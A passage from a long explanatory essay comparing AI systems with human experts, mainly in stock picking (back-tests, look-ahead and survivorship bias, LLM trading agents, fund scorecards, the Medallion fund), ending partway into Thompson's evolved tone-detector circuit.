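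But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors may also have reserved the program for the patients they were most concerned about. If the effect is real, nobody has shown how long it lasts. The review classes the finding as a signal that needs further study, which seems right for a single study of this kind.

A diagnostic tool could also teach the clinicians who use it. During the 2025 study at Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. The clinicians may instead have been learning to write notes that didn't trigger alerts, and researchers could only tell which by testing them with the tool switched off.

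### When wins on past cases carried over

The systems' advantage over experts carried over to clinical use best in image reading. Quick checking alone did not guarantee this, since the older mammography software also marked spots that a radiologist could check in seconds. The newer programs are probably more accurate, but clinics also use them differently. Radiologists using Vara's program saw a safety-net alert on only about 9 scans in 1,000, which was rare enough to make the alerts worth a second look. Transpara's score determines how many people read a scan, which saves work whether or not the radiologist believes the score.

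*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which a program looked for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its answers on the spot. The program detected the disease in 87.2% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of those who didn't. These results agree with the earlier tests on stored photographs, though the trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight.

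Other programs lost their advantage because they were less accurate in new settings. When outside researchers tested a program that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, its area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Language models have mostly remained accurate so far, but some of the benefit is lost before it reaches patients. Physicians in Goh's study scored only about 2 points higher with the help of a model that itself scored 92%. In Kenya, the model's advice appeared in the notes but made no clear difference to whether patients recovered. Neither MASAI nor the two colonoscopy trials measured whether the image programs reduced cancer deaths.

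## Stock picking tested on historical data

A back-test simulates how an investment rule would have done on historical data. Much of the evidence that programs pick stocks better than professionals comes from back-tests. Anyone with a database of old share prices can run one in an afternoon, but back-tests are easy to get wrong because whoever builds the program already knows which companies did well.

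### From old prices to a simulated portfolio

Suppose a team wants to simulate picking from 1,000 stocks, starting in January 2006. For each company, it collects inputs from the end of every month since 1980, such as the company's market value, its price relative to its profits, and how much its shares rose over the past year. It pairs each set of inputs with the return to be predicted, such as how far the stock beat or lagged the market in the following month. The 26 years up to 2005 give 312,000 examples.

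The team fits the model to the examples up to 2000 and uses those from 2001 to 2005 to choose between versions of it. It then enters the inputs for the end of December 2005 and gets a predicted return for each stock in January. The simulation ranks the 1,000 stocks, buys the top 100, and records what those 100 really returned. It does the same for February, and so on to the end of the data. Once a year, the team adds the latest examples and fits the model again. (Many academic studies also bet against the bottom 100 by selling them short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen.)

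Trading costs come off at the end. If the top 100 beat the average stock by 0.5% a month and 80 of the 100 change every month, the fund sells 80% of its portfolio and buys the same amount. At a cost of 0.2% per dollar traded, that is

(0.8 + 0.8) × 0.2% = 0.32%,

which leaves 0.18% of the original 0.5%.

The usual measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return above cash divided by its volatility (how widely the returns vary from year to year). A portfolio that returns 11% a year when cash pays 3%, with a volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of (11 − 3) ÷ 16 = 0.5. A stock-picking rule that earns a high return by taking large risks can still have a poor Sharpe ratio.

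Many of these models are random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree sorts stocks by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company is worth less than a billion dollars or whether its shares fell last month. It then predicts a stock's return by averaging the returns of past stocks with the same answers. A single tree picks up many chance patterns, so the program builds hundreds and averages their predictions. It builds each tree from a random sample of the examples and considers a random selection of inputs at each question, so errors peculiar to one tree tend to cancel out in the average. A person can follow how one tree reaches its prediction, but not how 500 trees together produce the average.

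*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2020), made such methods respectable in academic finance. The study compared how well linear formulas, trees and neural networks predicted the monthly returns of American stocks. The trees and networks did best, mainly because they let inputs interact (a fall in price may mean something different for a small company than for a large one), and portfolios built from their predictions were highly profitable in simulation. The study did not compare any of the methods with human stock pickers.

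### Adjusting the portfolios of 3,300 funds

*The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, a 2025 working paper by Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh of Stanford and Boston College, compares professional fund managers with an "AI analyst". The researchers built the model and used it to adjust the portfolios that about 3,300 American mutual funds held between 1990 and 2020. The funds were all actively managed, meaning that a manager chose their stocks.

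CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) describes the model as a random forest with 170 inputs. The researchers retrained it every year on all the data since 1980. The inputs came from public sources and included company accounts, interest rates, credit ratings, the tone of company filings, and human analysts' forecasts, so the model had some expert opinion to work with.

Walsh (2025) explains how the adjustment worked in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*. Each quarter, the model sorted stocks into ten groups by expected performance. Where it could, the program then swapped a fund's less promising stocks for similar ones in a better group. It sold particularly bad holdings and put the money in an index fund, which holds the whole market or a large part of it. The program had to preserve features such as the fund's size and number of stocks, so a fund for large companies could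 not become a fund of tiny ones. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the result, reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings, and started again.

The managers had earned an average of $2.8 million a quarter in alpha, which is risk-adjusted return above a benchmark, in this case a portfolio of stocks with similar characteristics. The program's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter and improved the lifetime results of 93% of the funds.

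The gain was in alpha, but news reports described it as a sixfold increase in returns. If the average fund charged 1.2% a year, its fees of $3.6 million a quarter imply that it held about $1.2 billion. On that assumption, the manager's alpha was about 0.2% of the fund per quarter, and the program added about 1.4%. That is still a very large gain for such a constrained method. DeHaan told McKenna, in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager*, that the researchers' first reaction was "This is not real". They spent a year looking for a mistake and found none.

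The most important inputs were surprisingly plain, such as a company's size and the dollar value of trading in its shares. The forest combined them in complicated ways, but it did not depend on obscure facts that the managers had missed. McKenna also reports that the program improved most portfolios by reducing their risk, often by moving money from stocks it rated badly into index funds. When it built whole portfolios itself, it did equally well and put an average of 42% into index funds.

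Much of the gain may therefore have come from avoiding bad stocks. Suppose a $100 million fund has $20 million in stocks that will lag the market by 2% over the quarter. Moving that $20 million into an index fund gains $400,000 relative to keeping the stocks, without anyone having to find stocks that beat the market. Identifying the lagging stocks is a real skill, but it is less impressive than "stock-picking" sounds, and an investor who held only the index fund would have avoided the same shortfall.

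DeHaan and his colleagues mainly wanted to measure the cost of using public information. In standard theory, managers keep paying for research until another dollar of it brings in less than a dollar. If they passed up $17.1 million a quarter, earning it must have cost them at least that much, nearly five times the average fund's fees. But part of the sum has a simpler explanation. Leo Breiman published the random forest in its standard form in 2001, so managers could not have bought the tool at any reasonable price during the first third of the simulation.

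DeHaan calls the study a thought experiment in which one investor goes back to 1990 with a machine that nobody else has. Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if everyone used it. The simulation does not capture this effect, because its purchases do not move the historical prices and no rival runs the same program.

### Forecasts of human analysts

Investment banks and brokers employ analysts to predict what a company's shares will cost in 12 months. These target prices are plentiful, and they record expert judgement more directly than a fund's holdings do. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built a model that makes predictions from company accounts, disclosures and economic indicators. They reported that its predictions beat those of most of the analysts.

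According to Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?*, the version published in 2024 used a sample of 1,153,565 forecasts that 11,890 analysts made between 2001 and 2018. For each forecast, the model made its own prediction for the same stock, using only information from before the analyst's forecast. Unlike deHaan and his colleagues, Cao and colleagues left the analysts' forecasts out of the model's inputs.

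The model's forecast was more accurate than the analyst's in 54.5% of cases. With more than a million forecasts, that margin is unlikely to be due to chance, but analysts were still more accurate in 45.5% of cases. The 7.3% of analysts who had outperformed their peers in each of the previous five years nearly matched the model, beating it 49.3% of the time. Analysts also did better with small companies, companies in financial trouble and industries that were changing quickly.

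A forecast can be more accurate than an analyst's and still be useless for choosing stocks. Analysts' target prices tend to be too optimistic, partly because analysts have commercial reasons to please the companies they cover. Suppose analysts predict a 20% rise for every stock and the average stock rises 8%. A program that predicts 8% for every stock will be closer whenever a stock rises by less than 14%, which is probably more than half the time, but its forecasts give no reason to choose one stock over another. Economic indicators contributed the most to the model's accuracy (27.6%), but they are the same for every company in a given month, so they can help to rank companies only in combination with data that differ between companies.

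The better evidence that the model can pick stocks is that following its advice earned 0.50% to 0.72% a month more than following the analysts' advice, or 6% to 9% a year compounded. But the analysts' advice lost money, so the model could have beaten it without making a profit.

Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. The combined version was more accurate than the original model in 54.8% of cases. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the original model's. The "man + machine" in the paper's title refers to this combination, although no analyst worked with the program. The analysts' forecasts clearly contained information that the model lacked, and analysts beat the model 69.2% of the time when predicting a company's earnings rather than its share price.

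Fund managers' trades are easier to predict than stocks' performance. In *Mimicking Finance* (2026), Cohen, Lu and Nguyen predicted the direction of 71% of mutual fund managers' trades from the managers' past behaviour. The least predictable managers had the best results. A program that imitated the average manager would therefore copy the profession's less valuable work, and it may imitate the best managers least accurately.

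### The best of a thousand worthless rules

A back-test costs almost nothing, so a team can run thousands and publish the best. Consider a rule that has no value at all. Its true Sharpe ratio is zero, but over a period of T years luck will give it a measured ratio somewhere around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. For ten years of data, that is

1 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.32.

If somebody tries 1,000 unrelated rules of this kind, the luckiest will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above zero. Its measured Sharpe ratio will be

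3.24 × 0.32 ≈ 1.0,

twice that of the respectable portfolio in the earlier example. A single worthless rule has less than one chance in 1,000 of doing so well, so a reader who sees only the winner will think it must be real. With a million unrelated rules, the number that Kurzweil's FatKat project started from, the best would reach about 1.5. (Rules that resemble one another count as fewer tries, so the true figure would be lower. Breeding the winners for thousands of generations pushes the other way, since it searches for whatever fits the same old data.)

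The standard precaution is to keep some years of data aside and test only the final rule on them. This works only once, because if the team changes the rule after seeing the result and tests again, the reserved years become part of the data used to choose the rule.

DeHaan and his colleagues applied one procedure to every fund and reported all the results, so their headline results are not the best of many tries. The 3,300 funds own many of the same stocks, so they are far from 3,300 separate tests, but a lucky streak is unlikely to last three decades. Cao and colleagues also reported an average over all their forecasts. Readers of any back-test still have to trust that the team did not discard earlier models that gave worse results, because the published paper wouldn't show them.

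### Information from the future

A more embarrassing fault is look-ahead bias, in which the simulation uses information that was unavailable at the time. A single line of code can cause it. A 2023 paper in the Journal of Financial Economics reported that random forests and a related method could choose mutual funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year after costs. According to the financial writer Larry Swedroe, in *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds*, another team repeated the analysis two years later and traced the result to a coding error that gave the programs future information. The paper had passed peer review at a leading finance journal, where Cao and colleagues also published their results.

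The choice of stocks can give a simulation information from the future. For example, a simulation that starts in 2004 but picks only from companies in today's S&P 500, an index of large American companies, leaves out those that have since gone bankrupt or shrunk. This is called survivorship bias, and it makes almost any rule for buying shares look good.

The choice of inputs and methods can also bring later knowledge into a historical test. A researcher in 2020 knows from published papers which facts about a company predicted returns in the 1990s. Gu, Kelly and Xiu kept later prices out of the training by using only earlier years, but they chose the inputs from a literature that had largely appeared afterwards. An investor in 1990 would not have had that list, or modern neural networks. DeHaan and his colleagues also kept later prices out of the training, but their study has the same weakness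 in its early years. The problem is milder for Cao and colleagues, whose forecasts begin in 2001. It may not matter much for their claim about accuracy, since the analysts could have used better tools if they had had them.

Large language models make look-ahead bias much harder to prevent. A model that OpenAI trained in 2024 learned from thousands of articles about the crash of March 2020 and the recovery that followed. If a researcher gives it only the news from February 2020 and asks whether to buy, its answer can still draw on those articles. Sury, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, describes the 2025 paper *Profit Mirage*, which tested language-model strategies on periods before and after the end of their training data. Before that date, the simulated returns were sometimes thousands of percent. Afterwards, even the best strategies lost at least half of their performance, and many had no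 measurable return.

### What trading would have cost

Trading costs reduce returns most for rules that trade often or buy small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. Swedroe reports on a study that added realistic limits to machine-learning simulations. One popular input, short-term reversal (the tendency of shares that have just fallen to bounce back), added 0.41% a month without trading costs and 0.03% with them. Company size added 0.48% a month in the standard simulation, but worsened the results when the researchers excluded the smallest companies.

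This is awkward for deHaan and his colleagues, since size was one of the inputs their model relied on most. Their design reduces the problem somewhat, because the program traded only once a quarter and replaced stocks with similar ones in similar amounts. Neither Walsh nor McKenna mentions what the trades would have cost, but a rough estimate is possible. The program changed about half of the funds' combined portfolio each quarter, so its sales and purchases together were worth about as much as the funds themselves. Assuming the average fund held $1.2 billion, trading costs would have wiped out the gain only if they reached 1.4% of the value traded. Trading large companies' shares costs far less than that, but this is less certain for small companies in the early 1990s, when dealers charged much wider margins.

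The study that Swedroe describes also measured the value of more inputs separately from that of more complicated models. Adding inputs still helped under realistic conditions, though the gain shrank from about 1.20% a month to about 0.70%. Letting a model find complicated relationships between inputs helped only when it had many inputs, and then mainly in the least realistic simulations. The study also casts some doubt on the main finding of Gu, Kelly and Xiu, whose headline portfolio returns were calculated before trading costs.

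### Language models over twenty years

Several teams have published language-model agents that read news and prices and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The tests were often very small, and one covered three stocks over three months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent, with a framework called FINSABER. It uses data from 2004 to 2024, includes companies that later left the stock market, and charges a commission on every trade.

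Li and colleagues began with four famous stocks in a six-month period for which FinMem's developers had published results. The developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla. When Li and colleagues ran FinMem themselves, they got 0.93 with one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.40 with the larger GPT-4o. Both results beat holding Tesla, which lost money. For Microsoft, holding the shares gave a ratio of 0.97, better than FinMem's −0.55 and 0.79. By the formula above, a ratio measured over half a year has a standard deviation of about 1.4 from luck alone, so even 2.68 would have been weak evidence.

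Everyone also now knows that Tesla, Amazon, Netflix and Microsoft did well. For a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 at the start of each period. In one version they picked five at random, and in another they took those whose shares had recently risen most. They compared the agents with buying and holding the same stocks, and with ARIMA, a statistical forecasting method from the 1970s that extrapolates from past prices.

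| Strategy | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Random stocks: annual return | Rising stocks: Sharpe ratio | Rising stocks: annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |

Both agents had much lower Sharpe ratios than buying and holding, and the differences in performance were statistically significant. The only result in their favour is FinAgent's return of 14.0% a year on rising stocks. The estimated alpha was 6.6% a year, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). FinMem also traded so much that commissions took a share five to nine times as large as FinAgent's.

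Li and colleagues found that the agents were too cautious when the market was rising and took too much risk when it was falling. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.61 for buying and holding and 0.12 for FinAgent. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28 and −0.38. The second comparison rests on little data, because 2008 is the only clear case of such a year in the period.

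FINSABER deals with survivorship bias, short test periods and commissions, but it cannot remove the models' memory of the past. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that remembering old prices should have helped the agents, so it cannot explain why they lost. This is a good argument for a negative result, but if the agents had won, memory could have been the reason.

The retest also has limits. It averages the results of trading single stocks, which are much more volatile than a portfolio, so its Sharpe ratios are not comparable with a fund's. It counts commissions but not how large orders move the price. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the much stronger models released since then may trade better.

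Newer models are harder to test, however. The only data a model cannot have memorized comes from after its training ended, which for a model released this year means a few months. If an agent's true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, the test must last (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 years for a measured ratio of 0.5 to be two standard deviations above zero, and the model will be obsolete long before then.

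## Stock picking with real money

An investor who trades on a prediction changes the price that the prediction is about. Diagnosis doesn't have this problem, because appendicitis does not become rarer or harder to recognise when a program learns to recognise it. Suppose a program discovers that shares in small companies tend to rise from $100 to $103 in the month after a certain kind of announcement. The first fund to trade on this pattern buys at $100 and makes $3 a share. Once ten funds trade on it, they rush to buy when the announcement appears, and the price may jump to $102.80 within minutes. The price still reaches $103, as predicted, but the remaining 20 cents a share may not cover the cost of trading.

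In 2016, the finance professors David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how much such patterns fade, using nearly a hundred facts about companies that academic papers had reported as predictors of stock returns. For each one, they compared the profit from trading on it during the years the original paper had studied, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, the average profit was about a quarter lower in the second and more than half lower in the third. Few investors could have read the papers before publication, so the drop in the second period probably reflects luck in the original results. Much of the further drop presumably came from investors who had read the research and traded on it.

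Secret discoveries can also become less profitable if competitors make them independently. In 2006, Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described algorithmic trading to Duhigg as an arms race in which "the more competition exists, the smaller the profits."

### Sharpe's arithmetic

Unlike doctors, who could all get better at diagnosis at the same time, investors cannot all beat the market, because together they make up the market. Sharpe (1991) proves this in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* using only addition and division. He calls investors passive if they hold every stock in a market in proportion to its total value, as an index fund does, and active otherwise.

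Suppose a market is worth $100 billion, of which passive investors own $40 billion and active investors $60 billion. Over a year, it gains 10%, or $10 billion. The passive investors hold the same mix of stocks as the market, so they also gain 10%, or $4 billion. That leaves $6 billion for the active investors, which is also a 10% gain. Before costs, then, the average active dollar earns the same as the average passive dollar. If active management costs 1% a year and passive management 0.1%, the active investors end up with 9% and the passive ones with 9.9%.

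This proof holds however clever the investors are. If half of the active investors bought brilliant programs, they could do very well, but only at the expense of the other half. Sharpe allows that some active managers can win even after costs, and that professionals as a group could win if amateurs lost enough.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that even index funds have to trade, because companies issue and buy back shares and index providers replace one company with another. Active investors can make money by trading with them. This is an exception to the first half of Sharpe's result, but American stock funds have not earned enough from it to cover their costs.

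### Most managers trail an index

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, has compared active funds with its indices since 2002 in a scorecard called SPIVA. The company has an interest in the result because index funds pay to use its indices. The one-, three- and five-year figures below come from its *SPIVA By the Numbers*, and the newest figures come from *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026). The last row comes from Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure*.

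| Funds and index | Period | Share of funds that trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Large American companies, S&P 500 | First half of 2026 | 67% |
| The same | 2025 | 79% |
| The same | Three years to the end of 2025 | 67% |
| The same | Five years to the end of 2025 | 89% |
| All American stock funds, S&P 1500 | Twenty years to the end of 2025 | 95% |

*Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that a majority of large-company funds beat the S&P 500 in only three of the scorecard's 25 years. It is therefore easier for a program to beat most managers than to beat an index fund. An investor who held an S&P 500 fund throughout 2025 did better than nearly four out of five of the professionals, without predicting anything. Part of the success of deHaan's simulated analyst came from moving managers' money into index funds.

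An index is easier to beat in some markets than in others. In the first half of 2026, only 38% of American funds that invest in emerging markets trailed their index.

These figures depend on how S&P treats funds that close. It starts with every fund that existed at the beginning of the period, and counts a fund as a winner only if it both survived and beat the index. Swedroe reports that 47.3% of American stock funds survived the full twenty years. Only 5% of the original funds survived and won, but they make up nearly 11% of the survivors (5 ÷ 47.3), so somebody who looked only at surviving funds would think success was about twice as common as it was. Fund companies usually close their worst funds, so this survivorship bias nearly always makes the industry look better than it is. S&P's method slightly understates success, since it also counts a good fund as a loser if its owner merged it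 into another for business reasons.

Sharpe warned that the average fund's return can differ from the average dollar's, as happened in 2025. That year, 82.5% of funds that hold a broad mix of large companies trailed the S&P 500. These funds returned 14.3% on average, but 19.7% when Ganti weights them by size, because the biggest funds did best. The S&P 500 rose by about 16% before dividends, according to Al Bayan's *صناديق التحوط العالمية الكبرى تحقق مكاسب مضاعفة في 2025* (2026), so the average dollar in these funds beat the index even though most of the funds trailed it. Sharpe's arithmetic still holds because it covers all active investors, not only these funds.

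The research firm Morningstar separately compares active funds with index funds that people can buy, and finds much the same thing. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that 66% of the funds that bought large, fast-growing American companies two decades ago have closed, and that fewer than 1% outperformed. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, found that few stock funds kept up their outperformance, so picking last year's winners is not much help either.

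### The Medallion fund

The most successful publicly documented fund is run by computer. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former US government codebreaker, founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund began trading in 1988. *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. Renaissance's very high fees reduced the average to about 39%.

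These figures come from *The Man Who Solved the Market*, a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, rather than from published accounts. High returns were reported well before then. TurtleTrader's *Jim Simons* reprints a profile from about 2000 that gave Medallion 35.6% a year, compared with 17.9% for the S&P 500. The record is exceptional in every version, but the returns for individual years are less certain. For 2016, Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives 25% after fees, about ten points less than Zuckerman's table.

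Simons refused to explain his methods in any detail, according to Fortune (2024). Zuckerman describes a fund that holds thousands of positions at a time, some of them bets on a rise and some on a fall, for up to a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades.

That sounds barely better than tossing a coin, but the number of trades matters. Suppose each trade wins or loses $1. The average profit per trade is

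0.5075 − 0.4925 = $0.015.

Over 10,000 trades, the expected profit is $150, and luck typically moves the total by about $100 either way, so the fund would lose money about one time in 15. Over a million trades, the expected profit is $15,000, and luck typically moves the total by only $1,000, so a loss is practically impossible if the trades are unrelated. Trading costs of 1.5 cents a trade would wipe out the expected profit, and Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, suspects that Medallion must be extremely good at trading cheaply.

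Zuckerman told Whyte that people overlook another ingredient, "ample and cheap leverage", or trading with borrowed money. If a fund with $1 billion borrows another $6 billion and earns 10% on the total, it makes $700 million. After paying 5% interest on the loan, or $300 million, it keeps $400 million, a 40% return on its own money. Steady profits make borrowing this much far safer and make banks more willing to lend.

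Bradford Cornell, a finance professor emeritus at the University of California, Los Angeles, calculated that $100 invested in Medallion in 1988 would have become almost $399 million by the end of 2018, before fees. An investor who started with the same $100 and switched between American shares and Treasury bills every month with perfect foresight would have ended with only $331,288. The comparison is not quite fair, because a fund that makes thousands of separate bets with borrowed money has far more chances to profit than somebody who makes one decision a month. A consultant who reviewed Cornell's paper thought Medallion should be compared with high-speed trading firms, which need little capital, rather than investment funds. Nobody could have turned $100 into $399 million, because Medallion pays out its profits.

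Renaissance's Medallion fund closed to outside investors in 1993. Its returns after fees exceeded 29% in every year from 2010 to 2018, yet the fund stayed at about $10 billion because Renaissance took the profits out. It had to, if Harvey is right that the strategy works only on a limited scale, because trading with more money would have moved prices against the fund.

Outsiders can invest in other Renaissance funds, which do not follow Medallion's strategy. Their results have been much more ordinary:

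| Period | Medallion | Institutional Equities | Institutional Diversified Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% or more | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 2018 | 76% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 1 January to 17 April 2020 | about 10% | a loss of 7–9% | a loss of 7–9% |
| January to October 2026 | not reported | 12.3% | 22.4% |

The 2020 figures are from Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020), and the 2026 figures are from Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Medallion's 76% for 2018 is before fees, which overstates that year's gap, but the gap would still be large after fees. The same firm, with the same scientists and computers, has not been able to offer the public returns close to Medallion's.

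Medallion is strong evidence that computer-driven trading can beat human investors by a wide margin. It is weaker evidence that an algorithm can do so by itself, since Zuckerman credits the firm's talent and management as well as its data.

### Early firms that published no returns

Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard, two physicists who had used computers hidden in their shoes to predict roulette, helped found the Prediction Company in the early 1990s. The book *Out of Control* describes their method. Their software looked for brief patterns in market data, and they tested each model on recent years of data that they had not used to build it. The system produced twenty models at a time, and after statistical checks a team of six scientists chose one to trade with. Packard said they could predict 55% of market moves.

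By late 1993, the company was reporting success with real money, but its agreement with its investors prohibited it from revealing its performance. Farmer said it would take a few more years of data to prove "by scientific standards" that the profits were not a fluke.

The mathematician Andrew Colin was evolving rules for trading currencies at Citibank. The Economist reported in 1992 that Colin estimated his program could make 25% a year on its "notional dealing capital". The figure is not a record of what the bank earned.

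Even less evidence is available for Kurzweil's FatKat, the project behind the claim that evolved rules could outperform experienced analysts. Duhigg's 2006 article names a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market as an investor in the fund but gives no returns for it. The article does report that a competitor, Advanced Investment Partners, said funds using its model had returned more than 20% in 2005.

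Other firms were just as secretive. In *The Ultimate Money Machine*, Kelly (2007) profiled Michael Kearns, who was applying machine learning at the bank Lehman Brothers, and Michael Thiemann, who was building a trading program called Deep Green. Lehman would not discuss how it used computers to trade, and Thiemann would say little except that he was investing money for friends and family. Secrecy makes sense when a pattern stops being profitable once competitors trade on it. But it also protects firms that have found nothing, and outsiders can't tell which firms have found a profitable pattern.

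### Rules against judgement

Comparing whole groups of funds is less vulnerable to one firm's boasting. Kelly cites a consulting firm's study of funds that bought stock in large American companies between 2001 and 2005. The median fund run by "quants", who choose stocks by formula, returned 5.6% a year, and the median for other funds was 4.5%. Both supposedly beat the S&P 500 by at least five points a year. Funds do not usually do that well, so the sample probably left out many of the worst ones. Two months after Kelly's article appeared, many quantitative funds suffered sudden heavy losses.

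Harvey and colleagues made a more careful comparison in 2017, using hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. They separated systematic funds, which follow rules with little daily intervention, from discretionary funds, whose managers use their own judgement. After adjustment for risk, the two groups performed about equally well. (Harvey's co-authors worked for Man Group, which sells hedge funds, and they were arguing against investors' distrust of systematic ones.) Formulas did much better in studies in Meehl's tradition, where they nearly always at least matched human judgement and were often clearly better. A likely reason for the difference is that hedge funds compete with each other, so rivals would soon have copied any formula that worked very well, reducing its advantage.

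Systematic funds can use quite simple rules, so their record does not establish how well newer AI performs. Bridgewater's AIA Labs fund uses machine learning as the main basis for its decisions. NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026) says the fund has raised more than $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025. The S&P 500 rose more, and Bridgewater's main fund, Pure Alpha II, gained 34%. Neither is a proper benchmark, because the funds may have taken very different risks. Pure Alpha II had also returned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, so a comparison over one of those years might have favoured the AIA Labs fund.

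Ordinary investors have been able to buy an AI-run fund since 2017, when the exchange-traded fund AIEQ began using IBM's Watson to choose American stocks. The fund trailed the S&P 500 over its first six years.

### How long a record must be

One good year is almost no evidence of skill. Statisticians judge a record by its t-statistic, which divides the result by the amount that luck alone would typically produce. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of S and a record of T years, the expected t-statistic is about

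t = S × √T.

Researchers usually ask for at least 2, which a worthless strategy reaches about once in 44 tries. The time a good strategy needs depends heavily on its ratio:

| True ratio | Years needed for an expected t of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

The same table applies to a fund's lead over an index if the ratio is the average lead divided by how much the lead varies from year to year. A fund that beats its index by an average of one point a year, with a typical variation of five points, has a ratio of 0.2. Its manager would need a century of results to prove that the lead was real.

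Even these figures are optimistic. After 16 years, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of showing a t-statistic above 2, because luck is as likely to hurt it as to help. It needs about 32 years for an 80% chance. In that time, competitors may find the pattern or the firm may replace the program, so the record may describe a strategy that no longer exists.

The number of funds makes skill even harder to distinguish from luck. Among 1,000 funds with no skill and no costs, about 23 would reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck. Swedroe puts the share of active funds with statistically significant alpha at under 2%, which is no more than luck would produce. Costs lower every fund's returns, so a few of these managers may well be skilled, but this share alone is not enough to identify them. For Medallion, by contrast, even a Sharpe ratio of 1 over 31 years would give a t-statistic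 of 5.6, and if Zuckerman's figures are right, its true ratio was probably much higher. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a record like that, however many funds there are.

Language models have nothing close to such a record, though live trading keeps them from relying on remembered prices. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, not stocks, in a contest called Alpha Arena. After about two and a half weeks, two models had made money and four had lost it. Over such a short period, luck alone gives a measured Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of more than 4, so even a very high return would not have shown which model traded best.

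## Circuits evolved and measured in the laboratory

An investor may need decades of results to tell skill from luck, but an engineer can often find out in seconds whether a circuit works. Evolving a circuit depends on this speed, because a genetic algorithm has to score many thousands of candidates. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes in detail the best-known experiment of this kind, which Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran.

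### A tone detector without a clock

Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone (1,000 cycles a second) from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, which jump between a high and a low voltage. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit like this might decode data sent over a telephone line, but Thompson saw the task as a first step towards harder ones.

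He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections can be reset by loading new data. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had 64 × 64 cells, and he used only a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could combine two or three signals from its four neighbours in a simple logical function and send the result on, or pass a neighbour's signal straight through. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, described a complete circuit, and the number of possible strings has 542 digits.

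Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people told him that the task couldn't be done. A clock would have made it trivial, because a circuit with a clock that ticks a million times a second can count 1,000 ticks during each cycle of the slow tone and 100 during each cycle of the fast one. Each cell took less than 5 nanoseconds to pass on a signal, while one cycle of the slow tone lasts a million nanoseconds. A signal would have to go through at least 200,000 cells in a row to take that long, and the circuit had 100. It therefore needed loops, in which the output of some cells feeds back into earlier ones.

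### Scoring and breeding the designs

The program began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one into the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator (a device that adds up a voltage over time) measured the output during each burst. The fitness function was

fitness = 1/10 × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

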